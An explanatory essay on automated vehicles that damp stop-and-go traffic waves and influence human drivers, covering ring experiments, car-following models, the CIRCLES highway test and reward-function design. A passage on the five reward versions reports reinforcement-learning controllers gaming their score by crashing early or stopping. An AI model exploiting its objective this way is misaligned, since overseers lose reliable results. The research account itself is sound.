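# When an automated vehicle may reshape human drivers' behavior for collective benefit

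## How one car changes the driving of those around it

On a busy highway, the car ahead largely sets a driver's speed. The driver can close the gap a little or hang back, but cannot go faster than the car in front for long and has to brake when it brakes. The same is true for every driver further back in the lane, so each car affects how the people behind it drive, whether or not anyone means it to.

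An automated vehicle is a car in which software sets the speed and sometimes also the steering. It affects the drivers behind it much as any other car does, but engineers write its responses in advance and can choose them for their effect on other people. Some engineers have done this to weaken traffic jams, and others have designed cars that get a particular driver to yield, slow down or change lanes. Both groups work on mixed traffic, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road.

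### Jams that start without a bottleneck

The plainest example of drivers affecting one another is the stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backward along a road as each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) showed in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* that such a wave can form without an outside cause such as an accident, roadworks or a lane closure. They put 22 cars on a flat, 230-meter circular track in Japan, with about ten meters of road per car, and told the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h and follow the car ahead safely. At first the cars circulated smoothly. Then small variations in the gaps between them grew, and three minutes after the start, five cars had bunched into a jam and were coming to a stop while the rest drove at about 40 km/h.

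The jam moved backward around the circle at roughly 20 km/h, which is also the usual speed of jams on real highways. It kept its size because cars left the front as fast as others joined the back. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the jam to traffic density. Drivers never hold a perfectly steady speed. When cars are far apart, the small variations die away, but above a critical density they grow until the smooth flow breaks down. On this account, on-ramps and tunnels lead to jams by pushing the density past the critical value.

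Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, looked for that value on a larger ring, 314 meters around, inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. Traffic stayed smooth with up to 25 cars, was smooth at some times and jammed at others with 28 to 30, and jammed with more than 30. On the first day of testing, however, the student drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as the ring filled up, even with 40 cars on it. The team reasonably left most of that day's data out of the analysis, but the episode suggests that how people drive matters as well as how many of them there are. If so, a car that drives differently might affect whether a jam forms.

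A ring is an unusual road, and some traffic engineers hold that every real jam has a bottleneck behind it, even when nobody has looked far enough to find it. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) describes that dispute and offers evidence from an open road. In the experiment, 25 cars drove in single file along 3.2 kilometers of suburban avenue in Hefei, China, with no traffic lights and no overtaking. The lead driver held as constant a speed as possible, but the swings in speed grew toward the rear of the line. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some of the cars at the back occasionally stopped.

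So a jam can start without a bottleneck, but this doesn't show how many everyday jams do. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) consider the field data still too limited to sort waves by cause. They counted waves using cameras above 6.75 kilometers of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, treating each connected stretch of traffic below 15 mph as one wave. On each of six days in late 2022, they found between 36 and 166 waves per lane. The waves traveled backward at about 11 to 13 mph (18 to 21 km/h), close to the speed of the jam on the Japanese ring.

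### How a small dip in speed becomes a large one

Engineers describe the behavior of a single driver in a line with a car-following model, a formula that gives the driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car ahead. The same kind of formula can describe adaptive cruise control, the standard feature that keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used one that comes down to this:

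acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap grows with speed, since a faster car needs more room. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a delay, because sensors take time to register a change. In the cars that Gunter and colleagues tested, the best-fitting delay ranged from about 0.15 seconds to almost one second.

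Much of the trouble comes from drivers reacting late. When the car ahead slows, the driver behind takes a moment to respond, and the gap shrinks. If it shrinks too much, the driver can reopen it only by slowing below the leader's speed, so the next driver back faces a larger drop in speed than the first did. A line of cars has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line. Human drivers are prone to amplify these disturbances instead, as Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, and the ring experiments made this instability visible.

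Gunter and colleagues measured the growth directly. Seven identical cars, all on adaptive cruise control at its shortest gap setting, followed a leader that slowed from 50 mph to 44. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it. By the seventh follower, the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, at which point the cruise control shut off and the driver had to take over. If every car had enlarged the dip by the same factor, that factor would have been about 1.23, and the successive dips would have been 7.4, 9.0, 11.1, 13.6, 16.6, 20.4 and 25 mph.

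If the fourth follower instead has software that passes on only half of the dip that reaches it, it slows by 5.5 mph rather than 13.6. The three cars behind it amplify the dip as before, but the last one slows by about 10 mph and its cruise control stays on. Real lines of cars are less regular (in the Hefei experiment, the growth leveled off toward the rear at higher speeds), but this example illustrates wave damping, which means driving so that a stop-and-go wave weakens as it passes through the controlled car. The dip starts to grow again behind that car, so the result depends on how soon the next controlled car comes along. This is why the penetration rate, the share of vehicles in the traffic that are controlled automated vehicles, is important.

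### Side effects, wave damping and targeted influence

Much of automated vehicles' influence on other drivers is a side effect. Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, and all seven amplified disturbances at both their shortest and their longest gap settings. They did not compare the systems with human drivers, who may be worse. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a car-following model to recorded driving by people and by automated vehicles, then simulated mixtures of the two. Under most conditions, the automated followers were more prone than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances, and clusters of them made the problem worse. They also raised the road's capacity at medium and high speeds, so whether they help depends on traffic conditions.

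Side effects can also arise without anyone changing their habits. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers, recruited by email to university students, in a virtual-reality simulator and varied the share of automated trucks around them from 20% to 80%. The proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This drop doesn't show that the trucks made people more careful, because drivers kept the same distances as before behind each type of vehicle. They were behind trucks far more often, and they had always left trucks more room. That extra room may have more to do with trucks than with automation.

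Developers can now measure such effects in simulation before a vehicle reaches the road. The benchmark *Ego2Flow* (2026) scores driving software on the delay, safety, stability and energy use of all the traffic around it, including vehicles still waiting to enter the road.

Wave damping deliberately influences traffic as a whole rather than particular drivers. The car slows early and lets a larger gap open in front, then uses the gap to absorb the wave so that whoever is behind brakes less. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that a single controlled car dissolved the wave on a ring of about twenty cars, and that the wave came back when the automation was turned off. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and industry partners, tried the approach on Interstate 24 with 100 cars, about 5% of the traffic according to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page.

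The method makes driving worse for some people nearby. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) note in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that some designs require a gap of up to 320 meters, and that large gaps in earlier field experiments led other drivers to cut in and impatient ones to tailgate.

Targeted influence aims at a particular response from a particular driver. It relies on an influence-aware planner, which is software that predicts how a nearby driver will respond to each possible move and chooses a move partly for that response. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) models the encounter as a game in which the automated car moves first and the human driver reacts. Engineers write a reward function, the formula that the software tries to maximize, so that the highest-scoring move draws the human into using the road more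 efficiently. Each automated car accounts for its influence on only one human driver. The paper uses the word "manipulate" for what the car may do to that driver's actions.

*An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2023) extends the idea to several drivers at once, computing the automated cars' movements so that the human-driven cars around them behave in a desired way. This influence may wear off. In the experiments of *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people learned over repeated encounters to ignore or avoid the automated car.

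*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) draws the line differently. It separates "vehicle control influencing traffic," where the automated car responds only to what is ahead of it, from "traffic control," where it also responds to the vehicles behind. This distinction is useful for engineering, but it would put the Nashville cars, which used information from ahead, in the same class as ordinary cruise control. In judging whether a system is acceptable, what its designers intend and whether they single anyone out matter more than whether the car responds to vehicles behind it. Even these criteria don't give a sharp boundary, because a wave-damping car singles nobody out, yet the driver directly behind it feels its slowing far more than the driver half a mile back.

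### What "automated" means here

Most of the highway evidence on automated vehicles comes from cars with a person in the driver's seat. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the Nashville vehicles as partially automated. Each car always had a driver, and the software controlled only its speed, through a small computer that technicians had connected to the factory cruise control. The cars did not change lanes in the test zone. In the ring experiment with one controlled car, a person also steered that car. Even the 2023 planning framework assumes that automated cars stay in their lanes and affect others only by speeding up and slowing down.

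A manufacturer that wanted to influence traffic would not have to wait for driverless vehicles, because adaptive cruise control was already standard or optional on many best-selling cars in 2019.

### People who never agreed to it

Most of the people whose driving changes are third parties who do not own or ride in the automated vehicle and never agreed to interact with it. They usually cannot tell that it is affecting them. Ameli and colleagues write that traffic on the mornings of the Nashville test "seemed indistinguishable from typical rush hours," and a car that brakes gently and leaves some room looks much like a car with a patient driver.

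Many of the drivers affected may well be better off. Ji and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of Interstate 24 data to estimate what would happen if passenger cars drove smoothly through the same congestion. The cars would emit about 10% to 14% less carbon dioxide, with the same travel time and never more than a tenth of a mile behind their original position. This reduction is a calculation of what is possible, and no controller has yet achieved it across a whole highway. Even if the drivers probably benefit, someone has decided how they should drive without asking them. Whether that is ordinary traffic management, a favor or a form of manipulation depends on the particular system.

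Anyone deciding whether to approve a system that influences human drivers needs these facts in order, because the later judgments depend on the earlier ones. First, the controller must be able to smooth traffic among human drivers at a penetration rate the operator can reach. The developer must then define the benefit and say who receives it, and a test on a public highway must show that the benefit is real. If the system targets particular drivers, the approver must also know how it chooses its moves and what it assumes about those drivers. The effect must last after people have encountered the car many times. The approver can then judge whether the influence is permissible without consent, check the plan against existing law, and settle who sets the limits and how to enforce them.

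## Choosing a controller that smooths stop-and-go traffic

A wave-damping controller sets the speed of only one car. Whether it smooths traffic depends on how the drivers behind that car respond, so choosing a controller has to start with a description of how they drive.

### When a line of drivers is unstable

A common description is the optimal velocity model, a car-following model in which each driver has a preferred speed for every distance to the car ahead. Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as:

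acceleration = α × (V(s) − v) + β × (speed of car ahead − v)

Here v is the driver's own speed, s is the distance to the car ahead, and V(s) is the preferred speed at that distance. The number α sets how strongly the driver corrects toward the preferred speed, and β sets how strongly the driver reacts to a difference in speed. In one typical version, drivers prefer to stand still when the car ahead is within 5 meters and to go 30 m/s (67 mph) when it is at least 35 meters away. Between those distances, the preferred speed rises along a smooth curve.

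A line of such drivers is stable if

α + 2β > 2V′(s)

where V′(s) is the slope of that curve, or how much the preferred speed changes with each meter of distance. If the condition fails, small disturbances can grow into stop-and-go waves. When the slope is steep, losing a few meters calls for a much lower speed, so a driver who corrects slowly ends up braking harder than the car ahead did. Reacting to the speed difference helps because the speeds differ before the gap has changed much.

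For a driver with α = 0.6 and β = 0.9, values chosen for illustration, the left side is 2.4. At a distance of 30 meters, the preferred speed is 28 m/s and the right side is about 1.6, so the line is stable. At 20 meters, the preferred speed is 15 m/s and the right side is about 3.1, so the line is unstable. The same driver therefore amplifies waves only in heavier traffic, which fits the critical density in the Japanese ring experiments.

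The condition helps predict whether small disturbances grow, but not how they grow along a real line of cars. *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity* (2017) compared simulated lines with measured ones. With instability alone, the simulated swings in speed grew at an increasing rate toward the back, whereas in real lines the growth levels off. Adding random variation to the drivers' acceleration reproduced the real pattern. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016), which draws on the 25-car experiment in Hefei, also reports that drivers have no fixed preferred distance at a given speed, contrary to what the model assumes. If drivers keep creating new disturbances, a controller must keep working after it removes a wave.

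### How one car absorbs a slowdown

Suppose a leader slows from 20 m/s (45 mph) to 5 m/s for 8 seconds and then returns to 20 m/s. If we ignore the time spent braking and accelerating, the leader ends up 15 × 8 = 120 meters behind where it would otherwise have been. A car that copies the leader also slows to 5 m/s and loses 120 meters.

The controlled car instead drives at 15 m/s for 24 seconds, starting 16 seconds before the leader slows. It also loses 5 × 24 = 120 meters. For the first 16 seconds, the leader pulls away at 5 m/s, so the gap grows by 80 meters. For the next 8 seconds, the controlled car closes in at 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 80 meters. When the leader speeds up again, the gap is back to its original size and the followers are no later than they would have been. But they only had to slow to 15 m/s, and getting back to 20 m/s from there takes less than half the energy it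 takes from 5 m/s.

Engineers call this approach "slow-in, fast-out," or jam-absorption driving. It needs both room and advance warning, and the two go together:

| Warning before the leader slows | Speed the controlled car holds | Extra gap at its widest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 m/s | none |
| 4 seconds | 10 m/s | 40 m |
| 8 seconds | 12.5 m/s | 60 m |
| 16 seconds | 15 m/s | 80 m |
| 32 seconds | 17 m/s | 96 m |

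A 16-second warning is hard to provide. If the wave travels backward at 5 m/s and the leader approaches it at 20 m/s, the controlled car has to act while the slow traffic is still 400 meters ahead of the leader. The car's own sensors are unlikely to detect the wave through the traffic in between, so the information has to come from roadside equipment or other vehicles. The alternative is a controller that needs no forecast but smooths traffic less effectively.

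Other drivers are also more likely to move into the larger gap. Suppose two cars enter from the next lane when the gap is widest, and each takes up 25 meters, including the space in front of it. Only 30 of the 80 extra meters remain. If the controlled car stays at 15 m/s, it uses up those 30 meters in three seconds and must then slow to 5 m/s for the other five. A gentler option is to drop to 8.75 m/s at once and hold that speed for all eight seconds. In both cases the car loses 170 meters rather than 120, and everyone behind it arrives 2.5 seconds later.

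The space the two drivers left in their old lane partly offsets those 2.5 seconds. But the people behind the controlled car still lose that time, and if the software drops back to rebuild the gap, they lose more and a third driver may move in. Designers therefore usually limit how large the gap may grow.

The controlled car's own slowdown is another risk, because a drop from 20 to 15 m/s is a new disturbance for the drivers behind it. If each of them amplified it by the factor of 1.23 from the cruise-control test described earlier, the sixth would slow down by more than the original leader did. A long, gentle dip may grow less than that, but in simulations in *Theoretical conditions for restricting secondary jams in jam-absorption driving scenarios* (2019), a single absorbing car caused secondary jams in some runs and removed the jam cleanly in others. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave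 Suppression Strategies* (2025) suggests that secondary waves may account for much of the added travel time when a car tries to absorb closely spaced waves.

More recent work has succeeded with an easier case, the isolated wave. *Transforming Police-Car Swerving for Mitigating Isolated Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2026) turns an observed police maneuver into a strategy for one vehicle and two detectors, and reports that it suppresses such a wave without triggering others. But waves on a busy commuter highway are often not isolated; the cameras above Interstate 24 recorded dozens per lane each day.

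### One controlled car on a ring

Zheng and colleagues prove that a suitable controller in a single car can always stabilize traffic on a circular road where people drive all the other cars. Their proof uses a simplified version of the model above that holds for small disturbances, and they assume that the controller has data on every car on the road. The controller cannot bring about every state of traffic, since the distances between the cars must always add up to the length of the road. In their simulations, automating 5% of the cars raised the speed of traffic by about 6%.

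Stern, Cui and colleagues tested the idea with real drivers in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 meters around. University of Arizona employees drove all but one, which could switch between ordinary driving and wave damping. The researchers told the other drivers to follow as if in rush-hour traffic and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead." This kept the drivers from smoothing the waves themselves, so any improvement would come from the controlled car. Each run lasted seven to ten minutes, and the team let a wave persist for at least 45 seconds before switching the control on.

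They tried three ways of controlling the car:

- **FollowerStopper** holds a set speed whenever that is safe. As the gap shrinks, it blends the set speed with the speed of the car ahead, and at very short gaps it commands a stop. An outside observer chose the set speed.
- **A trained human driver** followed nearly the same rule without automation, after hearing "drive with an average speed of 14 miles per hour" and later a request for 16.
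- **A PI controller with saturation** needed no outside information. It averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap, and aimed for that average. It went up to 1 m/s faster when the gap was large and matched the car ahead when the gap was short.

The table compares the period with a wave and no control to the best period with control. "Speed variation" is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars.

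| | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel (liters per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Cars passing per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

These effects are large, and in the runs with FollowerStopper and the trained driver, the wave came back after the control ended. But there was only one run of each kind, and choosing the best period makes the effects look larger. The comparison also depends on the starting point. Before the wave formed in the PI controller's run, the cars used 17.7 liters per 100 km, and 2,160 cars passed per hour. The controller made the wave much weaker but did not bring traffic back to that state.

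The trained driver's result shows that the improvement came largely from the driving rule and did not require automation. A road authority could in principle get some of the benefit by training people who already drive the route for a living.

The FollowerStopper run also shows how sensitive the result is to the set speed. At 6.5 m/s the wave weakened but persisted, and slightly fewer cars got through than with no control. Traffic was smoothest at 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s the set speed was higher than the speed of the surrounding traffic, so the controlled car had to keep slowing down, and a wave formed again. An error of half a meter per second (about 1 mph) was enough to spoil the result. An observer can work out the right speed on a ring from the last lap, but nobody knows it in advance on a highway.

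The ring experiment used a single lane without overtaking, so it left out most of what could go wrong with a large gap. Other drivers could not cut into the gap or pass the controlled car. Lane changes also start new waves. Stern and colleagues recognize the problem and note that FollowerStopper left no large gap once the wave had gone, but say that measuring the benefit on urban freeways would require multi-lane experiments.

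A ring also gives the controller repeated chances to damp a wave, because whatever gets past the controlled car travels around the circle and meets it again. On a straight road, the wave continues to drivers the car can no longer help, until it reaches another controlled car. If 20 drivers in between each amplified a dip in speed by a factor of 1.23, the dip would grow 63-fold, and the next controlled car would have to remove more than 98% of it to bring it back to its original size. Real growth levels off well before that, but the calculation shows why success on a ring doesn't carry over directly to a straight road.

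*Virtual Rings on Highways* proposes to restore the loop by having a car further back in the line transmit its speed to the controlled car. In simulation, one controlled car receiving this information smoothed the line better than many automated cars that responded only to what was in front of them. The drawback is that the car further back needs a transmitter.

### Hand-designed and learned controllers

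In a hand-designed controller, engineers write each rule and can explain what it is for. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, built one for the highway. At every moment, their software calculates three accelerations and applies the lowest:

- The safety part works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.
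- The target part steers toward the speed that traffic would have without the wave. If there is information from further down the road, the software uses that. Otherwise it averages the speed of the car ahead over about the length of one stop-and-go cycle and adds a little when the gap is large.
- The anticipation part responds early to a change in the leader's speed, but with the least braking that will keep the car safe.

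When another car cuts in, the safety part of the controller can force sudden braking. Suppose both cars can brake at 6 m/s², the car ahead is doing 15 m/s, and the controlled car has to keep 5 meters in reserve. With a gap of 30 meters, its highest safe speed is about 23 m/s. If a car also doing 15 m/s cuts in and leaves a gap of 10 meters, that speed falls to about 17 m/s. A controlled car doing 20 m/s then has to brake immediately, which creates a new disturbance for the drivers behind it.

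Hayat and colleagues prove mathematically that the car will not hit the one ahead if it starts from a safe position and nobody makes an unsafe lane change. This guarantee also depends on the sensors, because the software can greatly overestimate the gap when the front sensor loses the car ahead, for example on a curve or a slope. This happened several times during their highway test, and they had to add a way of handling it. Because the controller has separate parts, an approver can at least ask about each of these conditions.

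A learned controller comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in simulated traffic and keeps those that earn a higher score on a reward function. It may find tactics that no engineer thought of, but it may also exploit flaws in the reward function or in the simulated drivers. A simple hand-written rule may be able to replace much of what the software learns. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers trained a controller on a simulated single-lane ring, then wrote a replacement that speeds up at a fixed rate when below a target speed, slows down at a fixed rate when above it, and otherwise does nothing.

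The researchers also trained controllers on a two-lane ring with 44 vehicles, where the automated car could change lanes. The learned car frequently flickered its turn signal. Differences in how it signaled significantly affected performance, and the researchers left the explanation to further work. Flickering a turn signal could confuse real drivers, though it may be harmless in a simulation, and an approver should not accept a behavior that its developers cannot explain.

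Much of this training takes place on single-lane rings, which *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) describes as a long-standing proxy for studying unstable traffic. A controller trained only on these rings is never exposed to drivers cutting in. Hand-designed controllers partly share this weakness, since Stern and colleagues also used simulated drivers to tune theirs. But they had only a few numbers to tune, each with a plain meaning, and could check them on the road.

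A sophisticated controller also offers less benefit than one might expect. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models*, Alanqary, Bayen and colleagues (2025) calculated the best possible driving for automated cars in a simulated line of 20 vehicles, first by minimizing the acceleration of every vehicle and then by minimizing only that of the automated cars. With one automated car, the line used 1.1% more fuel in the second case than in the first. With five, it used 2% more, partly because the automated cars no longer coordinated well with one another. At low penetration rates, then, an automated car that smooths only its own driving keeps the line's fuel use close to the optimum, and it needs no model of how the people behind it drive.

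A hand-designed controller is therefore the better starting point. A developer who proposes a learned controller should have to show that, in traffic where people change lanes, it outperforms a simple rule by enough to justify the extra testing.

### Why ordinary cruise control is not neutral

The cruise control already in many cars can make stop-and-go waves worse, as the seven-car test showed, so refusing a wave-damping system does not necessarily leave traffic as it was.

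None of the seven cruise-control systems that Gunter and colleagues tested meets the stability condition. In their equation, the desired gap increases with speed at a constant rate, the time gap, so α = k₁ × time gap, β = k₂ and V′ = 1 ÷ time gap. For the model they later used in the seven-car line, at its shortest setting, the left side of the condition is 0.72 and the right side is 2.44. Across all seven models and both settings, the left side is about 15% to 45% of the value required for stability. This calculation leaves out the sensor delay, which generally reduces stability further.

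The failure is worse in some cars than in others. In simulated lines, one car model's cruise control shut off once the line had more than four vehicles, while another's stayed on in lines of up to 15. For almost all the car models, disturbances grew more slowly at the longest gap setting. The simulations may also understate the problem. They predicted that the last car in the seven-car line would slow by 21 mph, but on the road it slowed by 25 mph.

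Other tests were more encouraging. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that the system in a 2015 luxury electric car was also unstable, but that a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reports a field test in which seven automated cars followed a leader at 20 and 30 km/h. Their speeds varied very little, and the variation grew only very slightly toward the back. Amplification is thus a result of how manufacturers tune these systems, not an unavoidable effect of automation.

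*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim against commercial cruise control. It compares measurements from the 25 human-driven cars in Hefei with a simulation that replaces the 24 followers with cars on cruise control, behind the same leader. When the leader drove steadily, the standard deviation of speed was 5.9 km/h in the human line and 31.4 km/h in the simulated one. The simulated cars were nearly stopped 36% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the human-driven cars. Across four scenarios, cruise control increased fuel use by 169% to 396%.

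Zhou and colleagues think the reason is that people vary their following distance. Most commercial systems keep a nearly constant time gap, but human drivers sometimes leave much more room, especially above a speed that varies by driver but is usually between 14 and 34 km/h. The extra room absorbs part of a slowdown before it reaches the next car, which is also how wave damping works. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly.

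The size of the effect is much less convincing. Zhou and colleagues compared real people with a model of one cruise-control system, using parameters from Gunter's team. That team collected data only above 25 mph (40 km/h), while traffic in three of the four scenarios averaged less than 30 km/h. In the most disturbed scenario, the simulated cars typically accelerated or braked at 8.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Real cars would not keep driving like that, because the system would shut off or the driver would take over.

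The human line also doesn't support the 2026 study's claim that people damp waves. The swings in speed grew toward the back of the Hefei line, as *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (2015) also reports. In the 2026 study's most disturbed scenario, the human drivers were nearly stopped 15% of the time. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that people amplify waves, and that a long line of identical cars on a badly tuned cruise control probably amplifies them more.

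An approver should therefore compare a wave-damping system with the traffic that would otherwise be on the road, including a growing number of cars on cruise control. Retuning cruise control might do as much good as adding a few wave-damping cars, and would not require large gaps.

### How many controlled cars, and how far apart

The simulation by Alanqary and colleagues gives the best idea of what each additional automated car contributes. Their line of 20 cars followed a leader whose speed came from a recording of stop-and-go traffic on Interstate 24. They placed one automated car directly behind the leader, then added others, with three human-driven cars between each automated car and the next. Every automated car had to stay between 5 and 120 meters from the car ahead.

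| Automated cars in a line of 20 | Reduction in the line's total fuel use | Added by the latest car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3% | 16.3 points |
| 2 | 21.4% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 24.4% | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 25.6% | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 26.0% | 0.4 points |

With one automated car, the smoothing was strongest just behind it and faded farther back, as the human drivers began to amplify what was left of the wave. Each additional automated car renewed the effect, but it had a weaker wave to smooth and fewer people behind it to help, so it added less benefit. Part of this decline may come from the calculation, because the researchers suspect their method did not find the best driving for the last automated car.

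These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The simulation has one lane, so nobody cuts in, and it gives the automated cars the leader's exact future speed. The first car is also in the best possible place, since halfway down the line it could have helped only half as many people.

The table also shows only the effect of adding controlled cars to the same 20 places, so it doesn't mean that one or two are enough for a highway. A second controlled car a kilometer behind the first would meet waves that had grown again, and could help nearly as much. The number needed depends on how far back each car's influence reaches. In the highway test by Hayat and colleagues, strong oscillations reappeared about 600 meters behind the controlled car. If each car in dense traffic takes up 25 to 30 meters, that distance holds 20 to 24 cars, about as many as on the ring. One controlled car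 for every 20 in each lane, a penetration rate of 5%, is therefore a reasonable first estimate.

That estimate assumes even spacing, which an operator can arrange with its own fleet but not with cars it sells to the public. If 5% of cars have the controller and they are scattered at random, there is a 36% chance that none of the next 20 cars behind a given point has one. That chance falls to 10% if about 11% of cars have the controller.

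## Deciding what counts as a benefit, and for whom

"Smoother traffic" is too vague a goal for training or tuning a controller, so someone first has to write a formula that scores each way of driving. The formula determines whose fuel, time and comfort count, and how much of one is worth giving up for another. A learned controller has most of these choices in its reward function, where an outsider can read them, while a hand-designed controller has them scattered among its rules.

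### The formula for the Nashville controller

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the learned controller that the CIRCLES consortium built for its 100-car test on Interstate 24. In training, the software received this score at every moment:

reward = 1 − c₁ × (own acceleration)² − c₂ × (own speed − target speed)² − c₃ × (average fuel use of the car and the drivers behind it) − c₄ × (1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large, otherwise 0)

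The weights c₁ to c₄ set how much each term matters. An outcome missing from the formula has no effect on what the software learns.

The fuel term covers the controlled car and a line of simulated human drivers behind it, 24 of them when the team introduced the term. All 25 vehicles count equally, so a full bus would have the same weight as a car with one person in it. Any vehicles beyond those 25 would not count. If the drivers behind arrive late or have to brake hard, this affects the score only through their fuel use.

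The acceleration term applies only to the controlled car. It squares the acceleration, so braking at 2 m/s² is penalized four times as heavily as braking at 1 m/s². The penalty makes the ride comfortable for the person in that car and tends to save fuel, but the formula has no matching term for the comfort of the people behind.

A central server calculates the target speed from commercial traffic data, which are about three minutes old and give one average speed across all lanes for each 500 to 800 meters of road. A wave moving backward at 5 m/s travels 900 meters in three minutes. The car therefore earns points for matching an estimate that may be out of date, and the data behind that estimate don't distinguish a fast lane from a queue for an exit.

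The gap term applies the same penalty to a gap that is too small, which endangers people, and one that is too large, which invites cut-ins and delay. Preventing collisions does not depend on this term, because the car's factory cruise control still keeps its own distance. But because the penalty is the same, readers cannot tell from the formula how the designers ranked danger against annoyance.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights for a related version that set the car's acceleration directly: 0.06 for fuel, 0.02 for the square of the acceleration, 0.6 for a gap outside the limits, and 0.005 for each second of following time. The hardest braking the software could order, 3 m/s², therefore carried a penalty of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, less than a third of the penalty for a gap outside the limits.

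The team found its settings by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the one that performs best. This is a sensible way to get a controller to work, but it doesn't show whether the weights match how much people care about fuel, comfort or space on the road.

### Five versions of the formula

The team went through five versions of the reward function before the test. The first rewarded the car for keeping its own fuel use low and accelerating gently. In simulation, the cars opened large gaps and crashed. Every term was a penalty, so a run that ended early collected fewer penalties. If each moment carries a one-point penalty, a crash after 50 moments scores −50, while a safe drive of 500 moments scores −500.

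The second version added one point for every moment of driving and a penalty for gaps outside set limits. The crashes and large gaps continued, and most of the trained controllers worsened fuel economy. Some saved fuel for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole.

In the third version, the team also counted the fuel used by the 24 drivers behind. The crashes stopped, and simulated fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole line and 27% for the controlled car, which did the smoothing. But the controlled car followed at the greatest distance the rules allowed. The fourth version fixed this with a small penalty that grew with the gap. It also received the target speed, and the gain for the line rose to 23%.

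The fifth version, which ran on the highway, adjusts the factory cruise control's speed and gap settings and leaves acceleration to the car. To make it work on nearly 100 cars, the team stopped giving the software the distance to the car ahead, so it had to learn to avoid bad gaps without being able to measure them. The gain stayed at 23%.

The third version counted the followers, but it also trained over a longer period and received the leader's recent speeds, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of counting them. Alanqary and colleagues calculated that a car that smooths only its own driving can do nearly as well, so counting followers may matter less than planning far enough ahead.

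Jang and colleagues also note that the most energy-efficient solution, if nothing prevents it, is "to simply come to a stop." The score counts fuel per second, and stationary cars burn very little per second, although their fuel economy per mile is terrible. The formula gives a sensible answer only because it also includes limits and penalties on large gaps, which do not measure fuel use.

### What the controller gave up in simulation

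Before the test, the team compared candidate controllers in simulated traffic where 4% of the cars were controlled. The table compares the learned controller meant for low speeds with traffic in which every car drives like a human. Each pair of figures covers two versions of the software that sets the target speed.

| Traffic | Speed without control | Fuel saved per mile | Vehicles getting through | Change in speed |
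|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 12 mph | 7% / 8% | +15% / +14% | +9% / +8% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 40 mph | 18% / 23% | +2% / +3% | −2% / −2% |
| Free flow | 72 mph | 25% / 29% | +2% / +1% | −28% / −34% |

Jang and colleagues call the fuel figures gains in fuel economy, but the underlying numbers show that they are reductions in fuel used per mile. In the 23% case, the line's fuel economy rose from 37.9 to 49.4 miles per gallon, which is a 30% gain in fuel economy and a 23% reduction in fuel used per mile. The results come from very few recorded drives, so they are better for ranking controllers than for forecasting savings.

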